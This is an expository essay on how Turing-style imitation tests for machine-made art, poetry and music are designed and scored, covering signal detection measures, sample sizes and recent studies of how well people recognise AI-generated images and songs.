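Noll's two photographs differed in quality, and the difference could have shown judges which work was the computer's, so he photocopied both until they matched. The copies also hid the size of Mondrian's canvas and his handling of paint, so the judges compared two designs rather than a painting and a print.

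This problem is worse in music. Turing's players type their messages so that their voices won't identify them, but music has no equally neutral form. Pachet and Roy (2015), in *(Manufac) Turing Tests for Music*, warn that a fantastic melody can do badly in a test because of a poor rendering, and that a bad tune can become a hit if the right person sings it. The remedy depends on whether the machine writes notes, as a score or a file of instructions for a synthesiser, or produces finished sound. If the same pianist plays a human's score and a machine's, listeners can judge only the composition, because the timing and touch are human in both. If the machine produces the sound, listeners may recognise the machine's work by a flaw in the audio and learn nothing about how well it composes.

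The composer David Cope ran the best-known early test with music. His program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, often called Emmy, wrote pieces in the style of dead composers. At the 1992 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, about 2,000 visitors took part in a comparison of Emmy's Mozart with real Mozart. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Cope claimed "absolutely no scientific value" for the test, but thought it suggested that machine-composed music "has some stylistic validity". He was right to be cautious, because a crowd that size can show how often visitors to an AI conference mistake a few chosen pieces for Mozart, but not how good the rest of Emmy's output was.

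It is difficult to avoid selecting only some of a system's pieces for a test. Pachet and Roy want judges to hear many pieces from each system, to rule out systems that can only vary the same tune, but this takes a long time and few people want to do it. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, find that imitation tests are still among the most common ways of having people evaluate musical systems, and also note that the pieces in a test may not represent a system's output.

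### One style or any style

Cope's visitors knew what style the machine was meant to imitate. Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins proposed a more formal discrimination test, in which people hear segments of human and machine music and try to tell them apart. The music can all be in one style, such as Bach's, or cover a wider range. They wanted a test that could disprove a claim about a musical program.

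Pease and Colton, in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, report that people in Pearce and Wiggins's experiments recognised pieces as machine-made when they were too strange or too predictable. Pearce and Wiggins took this to mean that pieces with a suitable amount of novelty do better in the test. They also argued that much creative work takes place within an existing style, and quoted the observation that the great symphonists did not invent the symphony. This is a reasonable defence of testing what Boden calls exploring a style. It does not cover a machine that breaks a style's rules to good effect, because judges could mark its work down for being strange. Whether imitation is the right goal at all is also disputed.

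A test restricted to one style is easier to interpret. Pachet and Roy point out that a good bossa nova guitar part depends on chord substitutions and slight shifts in timing, whereas an hour of lounge music depends on building up slowly and knowing how to end. They know of no evidence that these tasks have anything in common, so an average score across both would mean little. But the judges must know the style, and Lerch and colleagues note that a lay listener may not hear what distinguishes a Bach chorale from other classical music. This is a concern for large public tests such as the one for the program BachBot, which drew 2,336 participants through a website, more than any other human evaluation of machine music at the time, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020).

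### Finished works or works made to order

Christopher Ariza, who taught the MIT course, named two types of musical test. In a Musical Output Toy Test, judges compare finished pieces. In a Musical Directive Toy Test, they first give instructions to a human and a machine, for example to write a sad march, and then compare the results. Cope's test was an output test, as were Kurzweil's and Noll's tests outside music. A directive can expose a machine that has only prepared pieces or can write only one kind of piece. In an output test, whoever picks the pieces can hide both weaknesses.

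The word "toy" comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, he takes Turing's criterion to be total equivalence with human mental function, and ranks tests from "toy" fragments of what people can do, through written conversation, to robots that act in the physical world as we do. By this standard a musical test is a toy even when judges give instructions, because they can ask only for music, whereas Turing's interrogator moves from a sonnet to a sum to a chess problem. Ariza also saw a difficulty in the judging, since listeners have expectations about how human and computer music should sound, which makes a verdict on who made a piece partly music criticism.

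Ariza adds in the notes that every musical test up to then had been reported as a win for the computer. That record is less impressive than it sounds because the people who ran early tests, including Kurzweil, Noll and Cope, were often testing their own programs. The Neukom Institute at Dartmouth College separated the two roles in 2016, when it began a series of competitions with cash prizes for outside programmers. The contests covered short stories, sonnets and sets of dance music (Dartmouth, 2016). Entrants submitted code that generates new works, which makes it harder to win with a single lucky poem.

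No entry passed in the first year. Neukom Institute's *Competition Results!* (2016) explains that to pass, a sonnet program needed a majority of the judges to rate its poems as human. Each judge read ten sonnets, six by people and two by each of two programs, and every judge identified all ten correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each sonnet would do that about once in a thousand tries, so the judges could tell these programs' sonnets from the human ones.

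The dance music came closer. Dartmouth's *Can Robot Artists Create Human-Quality Work?* (2016) describes the judges as partygoers on a dance floor. The two best of the eight entries persuaded 39% and 38% of them that a human was responsible. Those figures are hard to interpret without the same figure for human DJs. If only 45% of the dancers had recognised a human set as human, 39% would be a very good result for a program.

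By 2018 the music contests had moved some way towards directive tests. Miller (2020) reports in *All of the Rules of Jazz* that programs could be asked to write in the style of the saxophonist Charlie Parker from a given lead sheet (a tune with chord symbols), or to write a chorale in Bach's style around a given soprano line.

### Boden's "and/or"

Dartmouth's rule for passing depends only on whether judges think a human made the work. Under the looser rule in Boden's *The Turing test and artistic creativity* (2010), an artistic program passes if its work is "indistinguishable from one produced by a human being" and/or people see it as having as much aesthetic value as human work. Boden concluded that programs had already passed on occasion, some at a world-class level. Her examples include Emmy and AARON, the artist Harold Cohen's program for making images to exhibit in galleries.

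The test is demanding if a program has to meet both criteria. Pease and Colton object that the "or" lets a program pass with work that everyone can recognise as a machine's, as long as it is interesting enough to exhibit. Another of Boden's examples is an artwork in which a computer-generated starfish, seemingly trapped inside a glass table, responded to visitors' movements and sounds. Pease and Colton call it beautiful but say that people conceived, designed and programmed it, and that the software did nothing remotely imaginative.

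They accept that Boden's criteria are useful for judging art, but think that calling them a Turing test confuses creativity with cultural impact. This seems right. Boden's evidence that people could not tell machine art from human art was also thin, consisting of anecdotes about critics who admired a work until they learned that a machine had made it. Even requiring both criteria might not be enough. Most of Noll's judges took the computer's picture for the human one, and most preferred it, although the program had done little more than place bars at random.

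### Why it matters whether judges can ask for more

Pease and Colton also object that the judges in nearly all of these tests can't follow up on what they see, which they think discards the main strength of Turing's game. They cite the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote that Turing's test blurs the line between "probing of behavior and probing of mechanisms".

A program that paints landscapes illustrates Hofstadter's point. It might produce a good picture by retrieving a stored one, by pasting together parts of others, or by working out a composition from scratch, and the result may look the same in each case. But if the judge asks for the same scene from the other side of the river, a program that retrieved a stored picture will fail, and one that pasted parts together will probably struggle. Each further request can rule out another way of working. Scientists often use this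 method to learn about mechanisms they cannot observe directly.

Hofstadter goes further and claims that any model of the mind that passes a deep enough test will match the structures of the brain, down to the level where thinking takes place. This claim is harder to accept, because two different mechanisms could give equally good answers to every question a judge has time to ask.

For an art test, Pease and Colton suggest putting requests like these to both a human artist and a program:

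- Draw something in the style of Picasso.
- Draw something warm.
- Change the rules of Impressionism and draw something in the new style.
- Show your best painting and explain why it is good.
- Say who or what has influenced your work.

They add that the program need not understand English, since someone could translate the requests into a form it can use. The request about Impressionism is the most interesting for Lovelace's question, because it requires what Boden calls transforming a style, though Riedl's rules would probably exclude it. Answers to the last two requests are weaker evidence about art, because a language model attached to an image generator could talk fluently about its influences however the generator had made the picture.

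### Playing with the machine

A musician can test a machine by playing with it, without using words. Dotov, Camarena and colleagues (2024), in *If Turing played piano with an artificial partner*, quote an early proposal for testing a program called Jam Factory. A musician would jam with the program and with another musician, both out of sight, for as long as desired, and then try to say which was the human. Pachet and Roy suggest a version for jazz professionals. A pianist, a bassist and a drummer improvise on a standard without looking at one another, then say whether each of the others was a machine. The players can set traps, such as stopping suddenly, repeating a pattern or switching to double time, to see whether the others notice.

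Dotov and colleagues had people improvise with a machine without hiding that it was one. Twenty adults with piano experience took eight-second turns with either another participant or the neural network MusicVAE. Everyone played one note at a time because the network could not produce chords. After each trial of just under two minutes, the players rated their partner and the experience. They generally rated the network lower than a human. Two of its eight versions were not rated significantly differently from a human on ease of interaction or on how connected players felt to their partner, but a study with so few players could easily miss a real difference. Those two versions used short phrases and stayed close to what the player had just played.

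The players knew which partner was the network, so this was not an imitation test, and knowing may have lowered their ratings. But the study does show that a model can compose well and still be hard to improvise with. The version of MusicVAE whose music was rated highest worked in 16-bar passages, and Dotov and colleagues had to drop it because listening to passages that long interrupted the exchange. In *Maxine's Turing Test*, Banerji (2012) had several improvisers play with a system called Maxine for a different purpose, to study how musicians themselves understand interaction.

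In *Evaluation of live human-computer music-making*, Stowell, Robertson and colleagues kept the players from knowing what controlled the accompaniment. Their system, B-Keeper, adjusts the tempo of a prepared accompaniment to match a live drummer. Eleven professional and semi-professional drummers each played along to two different accompaniments, three times each: once with B-Keeper controlling the tempo, once with a person controlling it by tapping the beat on a keyboard, and once with the tempo fixed. The person tapped every time so that the drummers could not tell by watching, and a computer chose the order without revealing it to anyone until the end. After each performance, the drummer marked a point on a triangle whose corners stood for the three possibilities.

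Going by the nearest corner, the drummers identified B-Keeper 43% of the time and the human 45%, when guessing would give about 33%. They mostly confused the two with each other. They recognised the fixed tempo more than 70% of the time, which makes the result much more convincing because it shows they were listening closely enough to notice a large difference. They also rated B-Keeper higher than the human. However, the human was at a disadvantage because he was one of the researchers, not an accompanist playing an instrument, and software smoothed out his taps before they reached the music.

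The only entry to pass in Dartmouth's 2017 contests, Music Plus One, was also an accompaniment system, according to the Neukom Institute's *Awards Announced for 2017 Turing Tests in Creative Arts* (2017). An accompanist mainly follows someone else, and B-Keeper does not write any notes. Passing such a test is good evidence that a machine responds to other players much as a musician would, but it has little bearing on Lovelace's claim, because the machine did not have to originate any music.

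## When do judges' answers show that they can tell the difference?

Organisers of imitation tests usually report a recognition rate, the share of judgements that name the right maker. But judges with the same ability can get different rates, and a rate near 50% doesn't always mean they were guessing.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, a study by Ewelina Gajewska of Warsaw University of Technology, illustrates most of the difficulties. She recruited 46 Polish master's students with a background in cognitive science or computer science. They judged work by human artists and images from DALL-E 2, a 2022 image generator from OpenAI. In five questions, the students saw a machine image and a human one and said which was the machine's. In three more, they saw one image and said whether a machine had made it.

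| What the judges saw | Share who were right |
|---|---|
| Pair: a dog as an astronaut (machine) and a cat | 50.0% |
| Pair: a dog smoking in the bath (machine) and a Labradoodle | 80.4% |
| Pair: Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* and a machine variation on it | 93.5% |
| Pair: two pictures of Donald Trump | 87.0% |
| Pair: an astronaut on a horse (machine) and a painting by Alan Bean | 65.2% |
| **All pairs** | **75.2%** |
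| Single: *Slow and Steady* by Mike Winkelmann (human) | 50.0% |
| Single: teddy bears mixing chemicals (machine) | 67.4% |
| Single: a melancholy puppy in a diner (machine) | 21.7% |
| **All single images** | **46.4%** |

Gajewska concludes that the students could recognise machine images in pairs but did no better than chance on single images, and that the outcome of such a test depends on how it is set up. Pairs are easier, but not by enough to explain these results.

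### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose a judge answers "human" 80% of the time without looking at the works. On average, this judge will get 80% of the human works right but only 20% of the machine works. The overall score will average 50% if there are equal numbers of each, and 40% if there are one human work and two machine works, as in Gajewska's single-image questions. So the score to expect from guessing depends on both the mix of works and how often the judge answers "human".

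In 1952, Turing described a game in which jurors question one hidden player at a time, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the Turing test. He worried that the jurors might say "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates a judge's ability from such habits. It assumes that each work gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is. Machine works seem more machine-like on average, but some human works seem more machine-like than some machine works. The judge sets a cut-off and answers "machine" to everything above it. The hit rate is the share of machine works that the judge calls machine-made, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human works that the judge calls machine-made.

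Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of work, measured in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot separate the two kinds of work. For response bias, a common measure is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the two averages:

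c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

A positive c means the judge leans towards "human", and a negative c means the judge leans towards "machine". The judge who says "human" 80% of the time has hit and false-alarm rates of 20%, so d′ is 0 and c is 0.84.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why the share of correct answers is a poor substitute for d′. Two people have to say which faces they have seen before. One correctly identifies 84% of the old faces but also says yes to 16% of the new ones. The other identifies 98% of the old faces but says yes to 50% of the new ones. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both. Their memories are equally good, but the second person is more willing to say yes.

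A bias toward answering "machine-made" can also make a poor judge look excellent. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the machine-made portraits, compared with 84.7% for people. But it also called most of the real photographs machine-made, getting just 31.8% of them right, compared with 85.7% for people. These rates give a d′ of roughly 1.3 for the model and 2.1 for people. If the test had included only machine-made portraits, the model would have ranked above people.

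The two measures can also change separately. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training raised the analysts' d′ by 0.36, while their bias did not shift significantly. If they had only learned to say "AI" more often, the result would not have shown that they were better at telling the difference.

The students in Gajewska's study called the two single machine images machine-made 44.6% of the time on average, and the human image 50% of the time. That gives a d′ of −0.14 and a c of 0.07. They had almost no bias, so a habit of saying "human" does not explain their low score. But the estimate is shaky because the false-alarm rate comes from a single picture.

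### How much easier are pairs?

A judge of single works compares each impression with a cut-off. If the cut-off is midway between the two averages, a typical work lies only half of d′ away from it. A judge of pairs compares two impressions with each other, and these are a full d′ apart on average. The comparison is also noisier, because both impressions vary, which multiplies the standard deviation by √2. Writing Φ for the function that turns a position on the normal curve back into a share, the expected rates for an unbiased judge are:

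- single works: Φ(d′ / 2)
- pairs: Φ(d′ / √2)

Since d′/√2 is larger than d′/2, the same judge does better on pairs than on single works. At a d′ of 1, the formulas predict about 69% correct answers for single works and 76% for pairs. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* gives the same figure for pairs, but notes that judges who favour one position will do better when the right answer is in that position and worse when it isn't. Organisers should therefore vary which side the machine's work is on.

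The 75.2% score on pairs in Gajewska's study corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.96, since z(75.2%) is 0.68 and 0.68 × √2 is 0.96. Unbiased judges with that sensitivity should get about 68% of single works right, but the actual score was 46.4%. The difference in format therefore accounts for about 7 of the 29 percentage points between the two scores, leaving about 22 unexplained.

Because two of the three single images were the machine's, a strong bias towards "human" could in principle lower the score of judges with a d′ of 0.96 to 46%. But such judges would have to recognise the human picture as human about 96% of the time, and only half of the students did.

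Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of bias only if judges' impressions of both kinds of work follow normal curves with the same spread. Researchers can test this if judges rate how sure they are, but not if judges only answer "human" or "machine". The spread might well differ in an art test, for example if one program made all the machine works and dozens of artists made the human ones. The 68% is therefore approximate, but no reasonable correction would lower it to 46%.

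The pictures are a more likely explanation. Gajewska used different ones in each format, so she could not separate the effect of the format from that of the pictures. She could have done so by showing the same works to two groups of judges, in pairs to one group and singly to the other.

One pair also included *The Kiss*, which is among the most famous paintings in the world. Anyone who knows it can identify the machine's version by elimination, without noticing anything about machine art. Without that pair, the average falls to 70.7%, which predicts about 65% on single works.

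Gajewska took the machine images from OpenAI's own posts to make sure they were good and free of errors. As with Cope's chosen pieces, the results cannot show how often people would recognise typical output.

### What a score below 50% means

If judges of pairs do reliably worse than chance, they must see a difference between the works, because guessing would make them right about half of the time. They take that difference as a sign of the wrong maker, as most of Noll's judges did when they associated randomness with human creativity.

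*AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, a small study outside the arts, contains an extreme case. Three raters each compared 18 pairs of ranked lists of feared situations, which patients work through in therapy. In each pair, an expert wrote one list and ChatGPT wrote the other. One rater correctly identified ChatGPT's list in only one pair. Someone guessing by coin toss would do that badly about once in 14,000 attempts. Reversing all of this rater's answers would have made 17 of the 18 right. The other two raters were right in 16 of their 36 comparisons, which is close to chance, so the significant result for the group (17 of 54) comes mainly from one person.

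Stanislaw and Todorov attribute a negative d′ to sampling error or to people mixing up the response buttons. Consistent misreading is a third cause, and it seems to be the usual one in imitation tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then tried to pick the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt the persona of a slangy, introverted young person, they picked it over the real human 73% of the time. The rate was well above half in both groups of participants, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation.

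*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues instead that a machine can do no better than reduce judges to 50% accuracy, and that if they score lower, someone must have run the experiment incorrectly. This is true of a perfect imitation, because judges could only guess. But a machine can also exaggerate whatever judges believe to be human, which can push their accuracy below 50% even in a well-run experiment. Such a result reveals something about the judges' beliefs.

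Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, found that people judged machine-written poems to be human more often than they did poems by humans. "Indistinguishable" is therefore the wrong word in the statistical sense, because the readers' answers depended on who wrote the poem. A reader who learned of this tendency could do better than chance by reversing their answers.

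If judges rarely identify a machine picture correctly, they may simply have a habit of saying "human", so their answers need to be compared across pictures. Gajewska's puppy in the diner fooled 36 of the 46 students, or 78%. The same students called Winkelmann's picture human only 50% of the time and the teddy bears 33%, so they had no such general habit, and something about the puppy seemed human to them. Since most of them didn't call the teddy bears human, the puppy result can't be extended to DALL-E 2's work as a whole.

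This is also why it is wrong to call their overall 46.4% "random guessing". The rates for the two machine pictures each differed significantly from 50%, but in opposite directions, so the average hides both differences. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) has a similar problem. Visitors to a booth tried to tell human critiques of paintings from a language model's, and were right 51.4% of the time on average. On one of the five questions, however, they mistook the machine's critique for the human one significantly more often than expected by chance.

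### Why 50% and not 70%?

Gajewska also compares her rates with 70%, which she mistakenly treats as Turing's threshold for success. The figure comes from his prediction that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* makes the same mistake when it describes 30% of judges deceived as Turing's original benchmark.

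The choice of threshold changes the conclusion. Gajewska writes that the machine deceived judges at least 30% of the time in both formats, but on pairs the rate was 24.8%. Her claim depends on the fact that the judges' accuracy on pairs, 75.2%, is not significantly above 70%. That accuracy is still far above 50%. Under the 70% rule, a machine can pass even though judges recognise its work more than twice as often as they miss it.

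Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call the 30% target arbitrary and argue for 50%, because at that rate interrogators do no better than chance. This standard is better for pairs, but it can still mislead for single works, as their own experiment shows. Each interrogator talked to one witness, either a human or a machine. Interrogators called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%, so Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed. But interrogators called real humans human 67% of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4 (p = 0.017).

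The interrogators could therefore tell the difference to some extent. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory* gives a formula for the share of correct answers when both kinds are equally common: 0.5 + (hits − false alarms) / 2. Here the hit rate is 46% and the false-alarm rate is 33%, so interrogators would be right 56.5% of the time, with a d′ of about 0.34. Even this weak ability contradicts the study's title. As with Dartmouth's dance music, the machine's rate has to be compared with the rate for humans, because there is no reason to expect either to be 50%.

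Another benchmark is how often interrogators go wrong when a man pretends to be a woman, as in Turing's original game. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran that game alongside the machine version, and only one participant misidentified the language model. A similar test for pictures could compare how often people mistake a machine's Klimt for a real one with how often they mistake a skilled human forgery for one. This would be fairer than expecting the machine to match Klimt himself.

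Any pass mark discards information. If the mark is 70%, a machine that judges recognise 51% of the time and one they recognise 69% of the time both pass. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) instead reports sensitivity and bias for a Turing test, and found that human interrogators could tell language models' answers from people's better than chance.

### Failing to find a difference

A significance test checks whether the results would be surprising if judges were only guessing. Unsurprising results are likely if judges are guessing, but also if the study was too small to reveal what they can do. So a rate of correct answers that is not significantly above 50% does not show that people cannot tell machine work from human work, though many researchers conclude that it does.

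Some of these tests use very small samples. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists a study in which eight surgeons "could not distinguish" applicants' personal statements from AI-written ones. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish because judges did not identify it significantly more often than chance over 36 games. With so few games, the judges would have had to be right about two-thirds of the time to reach significance. Under this rule, a machine is more likely to pass when there are fewer judges.

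*Creating a digital poet* (2026) is a larger study with the same weakness. Fifty readers each judged six poems, half of them by a language model with the pen name Naomi Efron, and were right 51% of the time. The paper reports this result under a heading that calls machine poetry indistinguishable from human poetry, but the 95% confidence interval is 44.8% to 57.2%, so the data fit both guessing and being right 57% of the time.

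To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 194 independent judgements:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

Claiming that judges cannot tell requires a different test, called an equivalence test. The researchers first choose a range of rates too close to 50% to matter, for example 45% to 55%. They then run two tests, one to rule out rates of 45% or less and the other to rule out rates of 55% or more. Only if both succeed can they say that the rate lies within the range. Even if the true rate is exactly 50%, an 80% chance of success takes far more data:

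n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

The range is a matter of judgement. A gallery might not care about a rate of 55%, but a publisher screening thousands of poems might. Researchers should choose the range before they see the results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one that fits the data.

Jones and Bergen address the problem of small studies by adding a control. In both experiments, interrogators also talked to ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and usually recognised it as a machine. Like the fixed tempo in Stowell and colleagues' drumming test, this control shows that the judges could detect a large difference. It does not show that they would have detected a small one, so an equivalence test is still needed alongside it.

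### Many judges, few works

The sample sizes above assume that the judgements are independent, but they usually aren't, because many people judge the same works. If one machine painting has a six-fingered hand, most judges will recognise it as machine-made, and a hundred correct answers about that painting are little more evidence than ten.

A standard formula estimates the loss by dividing the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people who judge each work and ρ is the correlation between their results on the same work. If 50 judges each see the same 20 works, they make 1,000 judgements. With a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 judgements are equivalent to about 93 independent ones, less than half the number needed to detect a rate of 60%.

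Showing more works helps much more than recruiting more judges. With 20 works and a correlation of 0.2 between judgements of the same work, the total can never be worth more than 100 independent judgements, however many people take part. With 100 works and 10 judges for each, the 1,000 judgements are worth about 357 independent ones. Each judge's own answers may also be correlated, which would reduce these figures further.

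The correlation in Gajewska's single-image questions was about 0.2, although three pictures are too few to estimate it well. At that value, her 138 judgements give only about as much information as 14 independent ones. This is the most serious weakness of the 46.4% score, because the students might easily have scored 30% or 65% with other pictures.

Even a very large test can have this problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed 542,208 judgements from 11,123 people, all of the same 50 pictures. If the correlation there were also 0.2, those judgements would be no more informative than 250 independent ones for estimating how well people recognise machine pictures in general. They are much more informative about those particular pictures, which Chen and colleagues examine separately.

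### When machine-made works are rare

Most imitation tests contain roughly equal numbers of human and machine works. Outside a test, the proportions can be very different, which changes how likely a given verdict is to be correct.

Suppose a poetry competition has 1,000 entries, 100 of them machine-written, and a judge who correctly identifies 80% of each kind. The judge would label 80 of the machine poems as machine-written, but also 180 of the 900 human poems. Only 31% of those 260 labels would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of each kind, 80% of the poems the same judge labeled as machine-written would be.

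The judge's "human" verdicts are much more reliable, with 720 of 740 correct. But someone who called every poem human without reading any would be right 90% of the time, compared with the judge's 80%, and would identify none of the machine-written poems.

A more cautious judge can make fewer false accusations but will also catch fewer machine poems. A judge who is right 80% of the time about each kind of poem has a d′ of 1.68. If that judge raises the cut-off until only 5% of human poems seem suspicious, the false accusations fall from 180 to 45, but the judge catches only about 51 of the machine poems, and nearly half of the accusations are still wrong.

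## How well do people recognise machine-made pictures and music?

Recent tests with general audiences found recognition rates from about 50% to 85%. Much of this variation comes from how the organisers chose the works, which can matter more than how new the generator is.

### Portraits and photographs

The highest of these rates, an average of 85.2% correct, comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 adults each judged 20 images, one at a time, on their phones or computers. The images came from a pool of 210 that mixed real photographs with portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, as those generators worked in July 2025. Participants did about equally well on real and machine-made faces, but *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reports that people caught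 88.9% of Imagen's portraits and 80.4% of ChatGPT's.

Participants on computers scored 3.65 percentage points higher than those on phones. A larger screen shows more detail, though computer users may also have differed from phone users in other ways. Participants gave correct "AI" answers faster than correct "real" answers. This makes sense if they were looking for flaws, because they could answer "AI" as soon as they found one but had to check the whole picture before answering "real".

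Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports a score of only 54% on a similar task that was meant to be difficult. The 165 participants also saw 20 images per session, described as relatively simple portraits, but the set combined photographs from the web with carefully curated images from the generator Midjourney. The result therefore reflects how well people recognise Midjourney's more convincing pictures, not its pictures in general. The choice of real photographs may also matter. Those in the portrait study came from FFHQ, a standard collection of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a generator that favours polished studio portraits would stand out among ordinary snapshots.

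Pavão's title also claims more than the data can support. The participants made about 4,660 judgements, but all of them concerned the same 120 images. If the judgements were independent, 54% would be well above chance. With a correlation of 0.2 between judgements of the same image, they are equivalent to about 540 independent ones, and 54% falls just short of significance. The participants may have had a slight ability to tell these images apart, or no ability at all.

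Earlier studies disagreed just as much. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes one in which 50,444 people recognised 76% of synthetic photographs of people and 74% of real ones, and another in which 3,002 people scored slightly below 50% on images.

Microsoft's online quiz "Real or Not" covered more kinds of picture. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements made by some 12,500 players over one week in August 2024. Players saw 15 images, one at a time, from a collection of 350 real photographs and about 700 images made by generators including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. The team chose both easy and difficult images to get a realistic sample of what people see online. Players were right 62% of the time overall and 63% on the machine-made images, which implies about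 59% on the real ones.

Roca and colleagues call this only slightly better than flipping a coin. A player who answered "AI" every time would have scored higher, at about 68%, because two thirds of the images shown were machine-made. Even so, the players had some ability to tell the images apart, because they answered "AI" for 63% of the machine-made images but only 41% of the real ones.

Players did best with pictures of people and worst with natural and urban landscapes. Roca and colleagues suggest that people are so good at recognising faces that they notice small abnormalities in them. If so, the portrait study tested people on the subject they judge best, and its 85% figure would not apply to landscapes.

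Two kinds of machine-made image fooled players more than half of the time. The first was faces made by generative adversarial networks, a technique from 2014. Roca and colleagues point out that these faces look like amateur photographs, whereas the public has learned to recognise the studio finish of Midjourney and DALL-E images. The second was real photographs in which software had replaced a single object. The quiz counted "real" as a wrong answer for these pictures, even though most of each picture was real.

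The three hardest images in the quiz were real photographs. Only 12.6% of players recognised the hardest one as real. It shows American troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, with a helicopter's blades frozen by the fast shutter.

### Paintings and digital art

In these photographic tests, people mostly try to tell machine-made images from photographs, so the tests have little to do with creativity. Tests with paintings and drawings are closer to Lovelace's question, though most have had fewer participants.

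Razak (2026), in *Distinguishing Human from Machine*, showed 33 high-school art students six works by people and six by machines. The students were right 59.8% of the time overall but exactly 50% of the time on the machine works, which Razak equates with random guessing. They must therefore have been right about 70% of the time on the human works. Since they answered "machine" for half of the machine works but only about 30% of the human ones, they could tell the two apart to some extent, though they leaned towards answering "human". With only 12 works, another selection could easily have given different rates.

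The blogger Scott Alexander ran a far larger test in 2024, the AI Art Turing Test, which produced the judgements that Chen and colleagues later analysed. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* explains how he chose the pictures. The 24 human pictures included paintings by Gauguin, Klee and Basquiat as well as recent digital art. People who make AI art supplied most of the 26 machine-made pictures, and Alexander rejected submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands. He mostly avoided DALL-E's familiar style. He also left out human pictures containing things that generators of the time handled badly, such as text and complicated wrestling poses.

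The roughly 11,000 entrants were right 60.6% of the time on average. They recognised about 60% of the machine-made pictures, which implies that they recognised about 61% of the human ones. Alexander says that his choices made the set unrepresentative. The test measures how well people recognise machine art from subtle differences in style and quality once someone has removed the obvious clues.

Entrants relied heavily on style, although Alexander had warned them not to. He estimated that if half the pictures in each style had been human-made, entrants would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century-style pictures human, but only 31% of the digital ones. This habit limits accuracy, because someone who calls 75 out of 100 pictures human when only 50 are can get at most 75 right. It misled entrants most on the Impressionist pictures, where as a group they judged the only human painting, a Gauguin,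 to be machine-made and all the others to be human.

Matching each human painting with a machine-made counterpart stops judges from relying on style in this way. *Judging AI-generated paintings* (Huang, Shen and Gan, 2026) did this, but used only six pairs for 356 judges. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* used 50 pairs, and people picked out the machine's work more often than chance. A separate group, who didn't know who had made the works, preferred the machine's. People can therefore prefer machine art and still recognise it.

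### Can only 3% of listeners tell?

The most widely repeated figure about machine music comes from an October 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos for the streaming service Deezer. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of 9,000 adults in eight countries "couldn't tell the difference" in a blind test with two AI songs and one real song. The announcement also promoted Deezer's own tool for detecting AI music. By August 2026, the finding had become a headline in *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* (Sayers, 2026), which said that only 3% of listeners can tell the difference.

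Deezer's announcement does not spell out the scoring rule, but O'Brien explains it in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article for the technology site The Verge. Listeners had to say which of the three tracks, if any, were entirely AI-generated, and anyone who did not get all three right counted as a failure. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would succeed 12.5% of the time (½ × ½ × ½).

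The listeners did much worse than that, but we can infer very little about how often they were right from the 3% who identified all three tracks correctly. The overall recognition rate could be anywhere from 3%, if everyone else got every track wrong, to 68%, if everyone else got two of the three right.

Listeners could produce this result just by tending to answer "human". If they cannot hear any difference and call each track human 80% of the time, they will get all three right in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% of cases. The same 3% could also come from listeners who recognised both AI songs but thought the real one was AI too. The choice of songs makes this hard to rule out. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy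 Lucy. Three songs are also too few to represent AI music, however many people hear them.

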